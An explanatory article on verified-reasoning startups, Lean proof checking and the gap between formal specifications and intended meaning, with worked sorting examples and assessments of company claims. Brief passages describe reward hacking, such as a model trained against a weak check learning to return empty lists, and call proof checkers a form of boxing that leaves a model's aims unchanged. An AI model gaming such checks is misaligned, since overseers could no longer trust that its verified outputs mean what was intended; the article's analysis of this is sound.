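# Verified-reasoning startups and their AI safety claims

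## Machine-checked proof and the words the companies use

Verified-reasoning startups build artificial intelligence systems whose output a computer can check by formal proof. The group, which includes Harmonic, Morph Labs and its successor Math Inc, Axiom, Theorem and Logical Intelligence, has been raising money since 2023. The companies make different promises about safety. Some promise an end to hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as true. Others promise software with a proof that certain faults cannot occur. The boldest claim is that checkable proofs will let people safely rely on AI far more capable than themselves.

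All of these promises depend on the proof assistant, a program that checks, step by step, whether a formally written proof establishes a formally written statement. Such programs are much older than the companies. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops the proof assistant Lean, writes in Asterisk that work on one called Coq began in 1984, and that by 2005 it had been used to formalize the proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map). Few mathematicians adopted proof assistants, because writing a proof in full formal detail takes far longer than writing it on paper. Proof assistants also only check proofs, so a person or another program has to find them.

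### Lean and the loop around it

Most of the startups use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a system that constructs explicit proofs and passes them to a small trusted kernel. The kernel does the final checking, so it is the part people have to trust. Its verdict doesn't depend on whether a professor wrote the proof or a language model guessed it.

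Tudor Achim, a co-founder of Harmonic, compared the kernel's work to chess in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A theorem is like the claim that legal moves can lead from one position to another, and the proof is the list of moves. The kernel checks that each move is legal and that the last one reaches the target position, but not whether that position is worth reaching.

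When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The three standard axioms are propositional extensionality (statements that imply each other count as equal), choice (one can pick an element from any non-empty collection) and quotient soundness (grouping objects by a relation makes related objects equal). The same manual tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all Lean checks, from what the theorem means.

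In the simplest arrangement, a language model proposes a formal proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns error messages so the model can try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, ran this loop at scale. They gave models a formal description of what a program should do, with blanks for the program and its proof. Before the checker ran, a script searched each attempt for known tricks, such as Lean's placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Each model had five attempts at most tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with largely automatic proof, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

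Those results are for general-purpose models from 2025 with no special training, and they were rising fast. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best result went from 68% to 96% in a little over a year. The results also measure how useful the models are, not whether the accepted proofs are sound. When the loop fails, the user gets no proof rather than a false one, so even a very unreliable model can work inside it. Achim said on The Cognitive Revolution that the part of Harmonic's system that sketches arguments in ordinary language makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". The system keeps whatever it can turn into an accepted proof and drops the rest.

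### A sorting function that returns nothing

The weak point of the arrangement is the statement at the top of the file. A specification is the formal statement of what a program, answer or system has to satisfy, and a person, or increasingly a model, has to write it. Suppose that someone wants a function that sorts lists of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. In Lean:

```lean
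def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs)

def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ok : InOrder emptySort :=
  fun xs => List.Pairwise.nil        -- accepted
```

The first definition is the specification. It requires that, for every list `xs`, each number in the output `f xs` is no greater than the numbers after it. The function `emptySort` ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers that could be out of order, and `List.Pairwise.nil` is the library's name for that fact. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem doesn't show that `emptySort` sorts its input.

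The missing condition is that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. This relation is `List.Perm`, for permutation, in Lean's library.

```lean
def CorrectSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs

theorem emptySort_correct : CorrectSort emptySort :=
  fun xs => ⟨List.Pairwise.nil, List.Perm.refl _⟩   -- rejected
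```

Now the proof fails. `List.Perm.refl` says that any list has the same elements as itself, but `[]` and `xs` are generally different lists. The new statement is false, so no proof of it can work. Given `[3, 1, 2]`, for example, the function loses all three numbers. A function that actually sorts does satisfy both conditions. The course notes *Week 9* use the same two conditions and contain a complete Lean proof for insertion sort, which puts each number into its place in an already ordered list.

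The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally stated and proved and what people meant or needed. The first version of the example has a very large gap, even though its proof is correct. The same case appears on a University of Washington lecture slide as a "classic mis-specification", with a different cheat, a program that overwrites the array with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. According to the slide, stable sorting, which leaves entries with equal keys in their original order, needs an even more complicated specification. Someone who sorts payments by date may well need a stable sort. `CorrectSort` also doesn't limit how long the function may take.

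Even careful people make mistakes here. The English text of *Week 9* tells students that a function returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition taken alone. It would not, though a function that returns its input unchanged would. The Lean definition a few lines later is correct, but no checker could have caught the mistake in the English, because Lean never processes that text.

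Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions written by models for each combination of language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task, so about a quarter of the accepted solutions solved a problem other than the intended one. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave the trivial solution, which the paper rightly does not count as cheating. The sample was small, and the benchmark's makers had produced many of the specifications by machine translation, so a customer who writes specifications carefully might do better.

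Translation matters because several of the companies want to automate it. In autoformalization, AI translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language such as Lean. This lets people who do not know Lean use a Lean-based system, but it also means that a model writes the specification instead of a person. Patrick Shafto, who manages a mathematics programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, listed "Is the formalization the same?" first among four open challenges in his early 2026 talk *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. He also called the progress of 2025 amazing, and his slides name Math Inc, Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom.

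Christian Szegedy, then at Google, suggested a remedy in 2020, as Marblestone recounts in Asterisk. One model would translate a text into formal code, another would translate the code back into English, and the result should match the original. This would catch many errors, but a kernel cannot check whether two English texts mean the same thing, so a person or a model has to judge that.

### What made the companies possible

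Harmonic's other founder, Vlad Tenev, explains on The Cognitive Revolution why the company started when it did. He says Lean was "essentially beta software" until 2023. Its fourth version matured in about the month Harmonic started, and around the same time OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write code and begin to reason.

Mathlib, the open library of mathematics in Lean, had meanwhile grown large enough to build on. A new proof can cite a theorem from Mathlib much as a program calls a function, so each addition shortens later proofs. Asterisk also credits the example of several Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, whose use of Lean drew in other mathematicians.

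In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reported that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the competition. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

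The training method mattered more to the startups than the medal. Very little human mathematics is written in Lean, so Google DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of them and trained on each one that Lean accepted, which made it better at harder problems. Other systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, a paper of April 2026, lists gold-medal performance by Harmonic's Aristotle at the 2025 olympiad. It also lists two systems, Axiom's AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students.

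### Three senses of "verified"

AlphaProof used Lean to check answers and to train the model. People call the results of both "verified", and they sometimes also use the word to mean that a system is safe.

In the strict sense, "verified" means that a proof checker has accepted a particular output, as one did with `emptySort_ok`. The claim covers one statement and its proof, and it is as strong as any claim in computing, provided the reader checks what the statement says.

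In the training sense, an automatic check has rewarded the model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces many outputs, a program accepts some of them, and training makes similar outputs more likely. The program may use Lean, software tests, or a comparison with a known answer. This training makes the model pass the check more often, but an output that no one has checked may still be wrong.

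The specification gap also has different effects in training. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that a machine-translated problem is sometimes not the one its author intended, but that this does little harm because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a sample of valid reasoning. For a customer, however, such a proof is a real problem. Training also suffers if the check itself is too weak. For example, rewarding any sorted output would teach a model to return empty lists.

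The broadest claim is that people know a system is safe in use. This claim covers the whole system in its surroundings, including who uses it, for what, and what else it can do. A proof can be part of the evidence, but a proof that a sorting routine is correct does not show that the program containing it sends the sorted records to the right person.

The founders' language moves between these senses. Asked about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, Achim said on The Cognitive Revolution that people pursue it largely to make sure a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. He said Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront by focusing on formally verified output". That is a fair claim to make to a mathematician who has read the theorem and wants to know whether the proof is right, but it goes too far as an answer about intent, because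 the kernel has no access to what the user intended. Tenev had been more careful earlier in the conversation, saying that a proof that passes needs no human referee, barring a bug in the kernel or a mistake in "how you've set up the statement".

"Trustworthy" can refer to either of two things that safety researchers distinguish, alignment and boxing. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is policing it. Boxing means making an AI system safe by restricting what passes between it and the world, whatever its aims. A proof checker that lets only the outputs it accepts pass from a model to its users is a form of boxing. It restricts what users receive without changing the model's aims. Training against the checker does alter the model, but it rewards finding proofs that pass, and a model could become very good at that with any number of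 different aims.

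## The companies, what they have built and what they have shown

Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc have produced most of the results behind the claims for verified reasoning. Some of these results have proofs in public Lean files that anyone can rerun. For others, the only evidence so far is the companies' own announcements.

Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded Harmonic in 2023. Tenev also runs the brokerage Robinhood, and Achim had been chief technology officer of Helm.ai, another AI company, according to the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute's *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here*. Harmonic raised $75 million in its first funding round in September 2024 and $100 million in its second in July 2025, the latter at a valuation of nearly $900 million, according to SVDaily's *Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B* (2025). Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding* reports a third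 round in November 2025, of $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Nvidia joined that round in January 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026).

Carina Hong left a doctorate in mathematics at Stanford and founded Axiom in March 2025. Seven months later the company raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). In March 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. It had about 20 employees at the time, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026).

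Math Inc has much less money, and its history is harder to follow. Morph Labs announced a system called Trinity in June 2025. Math Inc launched late that summer, led by Jesse Han and Christian Szegedy, and now lists Trinity's main result first among its own milestones. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, prepared the human input for Trinity and then worked on Math Inc's system, Gauss. The only figure for Math Inc's funding is weak. VCBacked's *Math*, a commercial database entry, puts it at $15 million in March 2026 and lists three investors. It omits Hack VC, which has published a post on why it invested, so the entry may be incomplete.

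The table also includes two smaller companies, Logical Intelligence and Lanyon AI, which work differently. The totals for Harmonic and Axiom are sums of the rounds above.

| Company | Started | Founders or leaders | Money raised | Main system | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 2023 | Tudor Achim, Vlad Tenev | $295 million | Aristotle | Mathematical superintelligence |
| Axiom | March 2025 | Carina Hong | $264 million | AxiomProver | An AI mathematician, and verified foundations for AI agents |
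| Math Inc, successor to Morph Labs | Late summer 2025 | Jesse Han, Christian Szegedy | $15 million (unconfirmed) | Gauss, after Trinity | Verified superintelligence by way of autoformalization |
| Logical Intelligence | – | Eve Bodnia | – | Aleph | Formally verified code for critical systems |
| Lanyon AI | Public since August 2026 | Jonathan Gorard, Ammar Hakim and others | $10.6 million | Lanyon | Provably correct scientific and technical code |

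Harmonic uses "mathematical superintelligence" to mean an AI that reasons mathematically better than any human. Morph Labs and Math Inc use "verified superintelligence" to mean very capable AI whose outputs come with checkable proofs. Hack VC's *Why we invested in Math Inc* forecasts that formal guarantees will become a "control layer" for power grids, financial settlement and defence, but everything Math Inc has demonstrated so far is in pure mathematics.

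### How Aristotle finds a proof

Harmonic has published the most detailed account of how such a system works. *Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) describes three parts: a search for formal proofs, a process that generates intermediate results, and a separate solver for geometry.

The search starts from a Lean file with gaps in it, each marked `sorry`. For any gap, Lean can show what is known at that point and what remains to be proved. A large language model reads this proof state and proposes a next step, such as splitting the problem into cases. Lean carries out the step and returns whatever still needs a proof. The same model estimates how promising each state is, and the search spends more effort on the more promising ones. When two routes lead to the same state, the search merges them.

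Proofs differ from chess in that a goal needs only one step that works, but a step that splits the goal into three cases works only if all three cases do. Aristotle therefore picks the step that looks best and works on the hardest of the resulting cases first, since a failure there makes work on the others pointless. It can also try to prove the opposite of a goal and, if that succeeds, drop the goal as false.

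For hard problems this is not enough, so a second process works in ordinary language. A model writes an informal proof, breaks it into a chain of short lemmas (intermediate results), and translates each lemma's statement into Lean. If Lean returns an error because a statement is malformed, the model corrects the statement. The search then tries to prove the lemmas, followed by the main theorem. If it can't prove the theorem, the model gets its list of lemmas back with the proved ones marked, keeps those, and writes new ones to go with them.

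The informal proofs contain mistakes. In one olympiad problem, the model confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, and drew a false conclusion. When Aristotle translated the argument into Lean, it could not prove the faulty step, so it repaired the argument while keeping the main idea. In this case, the formal check helped find a correct argument as well as filter the output.

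Geometry problems go to Yuclid, a program that works outside Lean. It repeatedly applies a fixed list of geometric rules and uses algebra to derive relations among lengths and angles.

Harmonic trained Aristotle's main model much as Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, on machine-translated problems and proofs of them that Lean accepted. When a problem came with an informal proof, another model judged whether the formal proof matched it, and the team discarded the proofs that didn't match. During the olympiad, Harmonic also retrained the model on records of its failed attempts and let it try those problems again.

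### Five olympiad problems

Harmonic used this system to solve five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human contestants needed full marks on five problems for a gold medal, so the company calls the result gold-medal level. The other AI systems that reached that level also failed to solve the sixth problem. The comparison with human contestants is loose, because the largest model in the search had more than 200 billion parameters and many copies of the lemma process ran in parallel.

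Harmonic stressed in its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, that the proofs needed no human checking. That is true of the proofs, but Harmonic's staff translated all the problems into Lean by hand, and only a reader can confirm that the translations are faithful. They are easy to check in this case because Olympiad problems are a few lines long and Harmonic put its Lean files on GitHub, where anyone can compare them with the official problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level that summer with solutions in ordinary language, which human judges had to read line by line.

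Harmonic's later claim to have been first is less well supported. In its funding announcement, it described Aristotle as the first model with formally verified solutions to five of the six problems. But in its technical report, it said that ByteDance's Seed-Prover had also achieved a gold-medal score with formal solutions at the same time.

Two smaller results in the technical report may matter more to working mathematicians. Aristotle proved several theorems that Mathlib lacked, including the basic fact that a matrix's eigenvalues are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. It also worked through several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook and found four exercises that were false as written, giving an explicit counterexample for each.

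In the textbook result, an AI prover did catch errors in the statements it received. It could because the exercises were false, and a search that also looks for refutations can expose false statements. Such a search would not expose a statement that is provable but too weak, like the first sorting specification.

Outsiders can now use Aristotle through a programming interface. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes one such use, a case study of the hardest problem from the 2009 olympiad. In October 2026 Harmonic extended the system to software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

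### Trinity and the abc result

Morph Labs and Math Inc took on published research instead of Olympiad problems, which are short and written by people who know that a neat solution exists. The companies translate known proofs into formal ones. They started with a theorem about how the prime factors of numbers relate to those of their sum.

The abc conjecture is about sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 1 + 8 = 9. The radical of the three numbers is the product of the different primes that divide them. Here the primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, smaller than the sum, 9. Such cases are rare. The conjecture says, roughly, that only finitely many triples have a radical much smaller than the sum. The theorem that Trinity formalized is far weaker. It says that among triples with numbers up to N, at most a constant times N^(2/3) are exceptions, once N is large enough.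 For N of one million, N^(2/3) is ten thousand, while there are about 300 billion triples. The conjecture is therefore true "almost always", which is how Morph Labs named its repository.

Members of the Lean community discussed the result on their forum the day it was announced. Srinivas (2025) opened the thread, *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, by asking whether people had edited Trinity's instructions so often that they were guiding it the way hands guide a Ouija board. Jason Rute replied that Morph Labs' blog post gave the impression that the system had started from the research paper alone, whereas the repository pointed to a blueprint written by people.

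A blueprint is a plan that breaks a proof into small numbered statements. The team confirmed at its presentation that people had written this one and added detail where the system got stuck. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, understood that Lichtman had supplied the statements and noted which earlier ones each depended on, but had not supplied the proofs. Eric Wieser, another participant, did not think the additions detracted from the result, since people who manage blueprints do the same for human contributors. Trinity therefore wrote the Lean code and filled in the arguments, following a plan that a mathematician had designed.

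The checking was unusually good. Martin Dvořák built the project on his own computer and found that the final theorem rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Bhavik Mehta, a mathematician who had been formalizing related material before any AI was involved, checked the harder question of whether the theorem meant what it was supposed to. He used Lean to prove that Trinity's definitions of the radical and of an exceptional triple agreed with ones he had already written, then derived his own version of the theorem from Trinity's. He also ran the code through a separate checking program, which it passed.

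Mehta's method is a general way to narrow the specification gap. A reader who trusts his short definitions does not need to read Trinity's, because Lean has confirmed that one follows from the other. But the method requires someone to write an independent formal statement first, and nobody has done that for most new work.

### Gauss and the Prime Number Theorem

In September 2025 Math Inc announced that Gauss had formalized the strong Prime Number Theorem. The ordinary theorem estimates how the primes thin out among large numbers, and the strong form tightly limits the error in that estimate. In *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) said the work completed a challenge that Alex Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024. According to Math Inc, the project has about 25,000 lines of Lean and 1,100 theorems and definitions.

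Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc answered questions about the work on the Lean forum and described the human contribution much more fully than the announcement had. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, said that people had written the blueprint, although a language model had produced some of its informal proofs. When Gauss failed on a step, mathematicians broke it into smaller ones. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Gauss generated four of the main files, and Math Inc adapted three others from the project that Kontorovich and Tao were leading.

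Rute asked what happened when Gauss mistranslated a lemma, and gave an example:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

This theorem states that 0 is less than 1, although it looks like the statement that a half is less than one. Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers by default, and natural-number division discards the remainder, so `1/2` is 0. Lean accepts the theorem, and the mistake becomes apparent only when a later proof needs the fact that a half is less than one. Poiroux replied that such things had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas and sometimes used them, and people had to step in when a mistranslated lemma could not be proved.

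These slips waste effort, but a useless lemma does not undermine the final theorem, because Lean accepts the last proof only if every step leading to it is valid. A reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it relies on. Rute counted about 30 definitions in this project and called them very basic. He doubted that the approach would carry over to areas of mathematics that depend on elaborate new definitions.

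Math Inc irritated some people by comparing the roughly three weeks Gauss took with the 18 months the earlier human project had taken. Rute pointed out that people had joined the earlier project partly to learn Lean, and that experts had formalized other versions of the theorem faster. Others on the forum found duplicate lemmas and asked whether Gauss could keep the code working as Lean and Mathlib changed. Kontorovich, who had known of the work for some weeks, called it a great achievement with "many caveats".

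### Sphere packing and the people already working on it

Math Inc's best-known result concerns how densely identical spheres can fill space. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards solved it in 24 dimensions with four colleagues. She won a Fields Medal for this work in 2022. In 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. They and several other mathematicians wrote a detailed blueprint and a lot of Lean code, including definitions of sphere packings and lattices that Mathlib did not have.

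Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* states that in early 2026 Gauss took five days to prove everything still missing in eight dimensions, which Hariharan's team had expected to take another six months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. Its only input was the research paper, though it could also search the literature. The total came to about 200,000 lines.

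For the eight-dimensional half of this result, people had chosen the definitions and planned the proof, as they had for Trinity, and Gauss completed a project that was well under way. Nobody wrote a blueprint for the 24-dimensional half. If Math Inc's account of its own process is accurate, within about half a year Gauss went from needing a mathematician to break the proof into parts to reading the paper by itself. Readers cannot confirm this from the finished Lean files, which do not record who helped.

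In Hariharan's account, given in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Math Inc contacted his team in the autumn of 2025, said it had formalized small parts of the project, shared some of them, and then went quiet. The team next heard that the whole eight-dimensional proof was done. "It was our project", he said, adding that the team had put two years into it. They had set aside part of the work for an undergraduate's thesis. Poiroux said Math Inc was too small to improve Gauss and keep up the collaboration at the same time. It had tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and the success had surprised its staff. He conceded that it might have looked like deliberate secrecy from outside, and said the company would be more careful. Math Inc's post mentions the collaboration and thanks the team, but doesn't mention the break in contact. The two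 groups now work together.

Baez (2026), in *AI and formalization*, pointed colleagues to a debate about companies that formalize famous results in a form people can't easily learn from, while depriving mathematicians of the credit for doing it first. A company could resolve either complaint without resolving the other, and neither casts doubt on the proof. But the mathematicians who lose the credit are also the people best able to judge whether the formal statements are right, so a company that drives them away loses its most competent reviewers.

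The line counts in these announcements are of little use for judging difficulty. The sphere-packing code peaked at 500,000 lines, and Math Inc had Gauss shorten it to 200,000 without changing what it proved. In *sloplib*, a forum thread on letting AI write its own library, Buzzard (2026) expected AI-written proofs to be ten times as long as they would otherwise be. Longer code is harder to maintain and reuse, though Lean checks a long proof as reliably as a short one.

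### Axiom's Putnam score and its papers

Axiom attracted attention in December 2025 when AxiomProver scored a perfect 120 on the Putnam. The best students scored 110, and the closest AI system with a reported result, from DeepSeek, scored 103, according to Web Directions' *Scaling Past Informal AI*.

AxiomProver had more time than the students did. It solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days, according to wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026). That source is a personal website that draws on other people's reports, so the split is less certain than the total. If it is right, AxiomProver scored at most 80 points out of 120 within the time limit. The extra time doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it matters when comparing "12 out of 12" with people's scores. Axiom published the material in a public repository, which Aryal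 (2026) cites in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, so others can inspect what Lean accepted.

The company has since moved on to research. People give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof. Axiom told Axios that five journals had accepted papers based on its proofs by May 2026 (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Humans wrote the articles. Referees judge whether an article is correct and interesting, and Lean checks whether the formal proof is complete. Someone still has to confirm that the article and the Lean file state the same theorem.

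Axiom Math lists twelve papers from August to October 2026 on its website, and Lean has checked more of some than of others. For four, the Lean proof assumes results from the published literature. For a fifth, on whether the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum is even or odd, Lean verified the algebraic identities at the centre of the argument. Axiom states these limits openly, but a headline that calls such a theorem "verified in Lean" leaves them out. The limits are reasonable, because much of the mathematics researchers rely on is not yet in Lean.

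A formal proof that assumes published results is only as reliable as those results, as one of the other papers shows. While formalizing a published proof of a theorem about finite groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to a claim used in the argument. The theorem has other valid proofs, and the company's mathematicians developed another, which AxiomProver formalized. If the engineers had instead assumed the published claim in a proof of something else, Lean would have accepted it.

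### Sixteen million lines of algebraic geometry

In November 2026 Axiom announced its largest project, a formal version of the Stacks Project. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project, an open reference work, in 2005. It covers material from college-level algebra to the most advanced parts of algebraic geometry. Aditya Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, which more than 600 people have built since 2017, has about two million lines.

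The agents ran in parallel and looked for their own tasks within a loose hierarchy set by Axiom's staff. A Lean expert at the company first trained them in what good code looks like, and Hong says they later developed this taste on their own. Ashvin Swaminathan, a member of the technical staff, said algebraic geometry had until then been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. If the library is sound, researchers in the field can now check new work in Lean without first building the basics.

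The library's soundness is harder to establish than that of any earlier result. The Prime Number Theorem project had one final theorem, so a mistranslated lemma along the way did no harm. But people will cite any of the library's thousands of results, so each has to mean the same thing as the original. Lean confirms that the proofs are valid, but if the definition of a geometric object were slightly too narrow, every theorem about it would apply to fewer things than a reader supposes.

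Later results in the library depend on earlier ones, so a badly wrong definition is likely to make something further on impossible to prove, and the agents would run into the problem. Subtler errors could survive. The natural remedy is for independent mathematicians to write their own versions of the main definitions and have Lean compare them, the method Bhavik Mehta used for Trinity. Neither Axiom nor the press has named an outside mathematician who has done this for Stacks. For now, the line count and the claim that the translation is faithful come only from the company.

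Hong publicly challenged "all the coding companies" to attempt formalization at this scale. One of them, Anthropic, was already close. It had used Claude, its general-purpose system, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, confirmed in that article that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He also said that AI-made formal proofs had become robust enough to build on, which supports the idea behind Axiom's library, though he was judging Anthropic's work.

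### Companies with other methods

Logical Intelligence, in San Francisco, says it is building an energy-based model. While an ordinary language model writes an answer piece by piece, an energy-based model gives each complete candidate answer a number, its energy, which is lower the better the answer satisfies the constraints. The system then looks for answers with low energy. The company's product, Aleph, is an agent that writes code and formal proofs. In a press release, Logical Intelligence (2026) claimed that Aleph solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems in formal language. The benchmark's makers wrote the formal statements, so the company could not make them easier. But the solutions to the original problems are public, so a high score is weaker evidence of original reasoning than AxiomProver's result on a new exam. The score also doesn't show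 whether Aleph's success came from the energy-based approach.

Theorem works on software instead of mathematics, and its claims depend on the case for verified software. Newer companies are taking the same approach with less money. Midas, which raised $10 million in early 2026, wants to check the outputs, training data and reasoning steps of AI systems before anyone relies on them, according to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*. Training data is an odd thing to prove correct, since someone would first have to define correct data formally. Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million in November 2026 for Alan, a tool that looks for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Its backers include the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early funding round at Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series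 A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

Lanyon AI was founded by mathematicians and physicists from Princeton. Most of the other companies have a model write code or a proof and then check it. In Lanyon's system, a language model writes only a specification, in a compact formal language, and conventional software expands that into the code and its proof together. If the specification fails its own checks, the system produces no code and the model tries again. In the company's announcement (Lanyon AI, 2026), chief executive Jonathan Gorard argues that the usual approach risks a mismatch between the code and the proof. That risk exists when the program is in a language such as C and the proof concerns a description of that program in Lean. It does not arise when both are in Lean, as in the sorting example, because the proof is then about the program itself.

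Lanyon says in its announcement that it is mathematically impossible for the generated code to depart from its formal specification. That may well be true if the software that expands the specification into code has no bugs, but the language model still wrote the specification. A simulation of a jet engine could match its specification exactly and still leave out a physical effect that the engineer cared about. Simon Barnett, whose firm Dimension led the $10.6 million round, went further than the company in the same announcement, saying that Lanyon's languages ensure that the specification matches the engineer's intent. Lanyon's method removes one source of error, the step from specification to code, but nothing in its description would give the software access to that intent.

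## The promise of answers without hallucination

In a press release of June 2024, before outsiders could use its system, Harmonic announced that its mathematical superintelligence "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations commonly found in other AI systems". Achim expected the system to matter wherever safety is paramount, such as in aerospace, cars and medical technology. The evidence in the release was more modest. With help from computer algebra software, the system had solved 83% of the problems in part of MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal language.

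A system can guarantee accuracy and still fail on 17% of problems, because it can give no answer when it finds no proof. But MiniF2F's problems are already written in formal language, so the score could not measure how well the system would translate a question asked in English.

A year later, Achim told TechCrunch that Harmonic does "guarantee that there's no hallucinations", but only within "quantitative reasoning domains", according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025).

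The company wants such a guarantee because of a thought experiment that Achim described on The Cognitive Revolution. In 2023 language models were bad at high-school mathematics, but only a year earlier they had struggled with the elementary-school kind. The founders asked what would happen in ten years if someone told a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. It would produce 100,000 pages, Achim said, "which you might as well throw in the trash". The proof would probably contain a mistake, and nobody could take in an argument that long anyway. Harmonic concluded that the model should write its proofs in Lean, whose kernel would find any mistake. Achim also expected formal output to be easier for people to digest.

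The worry about mistakes is well founded. If each step of an argument has a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that an argument with 100,000 steps has no mistakes is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Human referees cannot reliably check an argument of that length, since they would need years to read it and would make mistakes of their own.

### Mistakes that stay inside the search

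Achim does not claim that Harmonic's models have stopped hallucinating. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that seeking hallucination-free language models "doesn't really make much sense", because a model that never says anything false would also never try anything new. Aristotle tries many approaches that fail, and the kernel rejects them. The AI Report's *the math proof that was wrong for 2 years*, a newsletter introducing an interview with him, attributes to him the view that the problem is being unable to verify hallucinations, not the hallucinations themselves.

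That is a better claim than the one in the 2024 press release. It bases the guarantee on the checker, which covers the step from the formal statement to its proof. But users usually ask questions and read answers in English, and Lean doesn't check the translation into the formal statement or the translation back.

### From the question to the formal statement

Tenev told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew of no competitor as good as Harmonic at turning ordinary language into Lean, but he gave no error rate. Bursuc and colleagues' one-in-four rate of misdirected solutions came from a small sample of programs written by general-purpose models. It doesn't transfer to Aristotle, but it shows that such errors can be common.

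Even a low rate of mistranslation can make a large share of a system's answers to hard questions wrong. Suppose a system translates 90 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other ten, five become false statements, which it cannot prove, and five become true but much easier statements, which it always proves. If it can prove half of the 90 correct translations, it returns 50 answers, five of which answer the wrong question. If the questions are harder and it can prove only nine of the 90, it returns 14 answers, and the same five are now more than a third of the total. These numbers are invented, but the share of wrong answers generally rises in this way as the intended statements get harder to prove. A system that suddenly succeeds on a very hard problem may therefore have proved something easier.

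A mathematician who reads the formal statement will often notice a bad translation. Tenev hopes that Lean will also let "citizen mathematicians" solve open problems without interesting anyone at a university, since the Lean certificate would show whether they were right. But these users are the least likely to spot a bad translation, so they would still need someone else to read the formal statement, though that is far less work than refereeing the whole proof.

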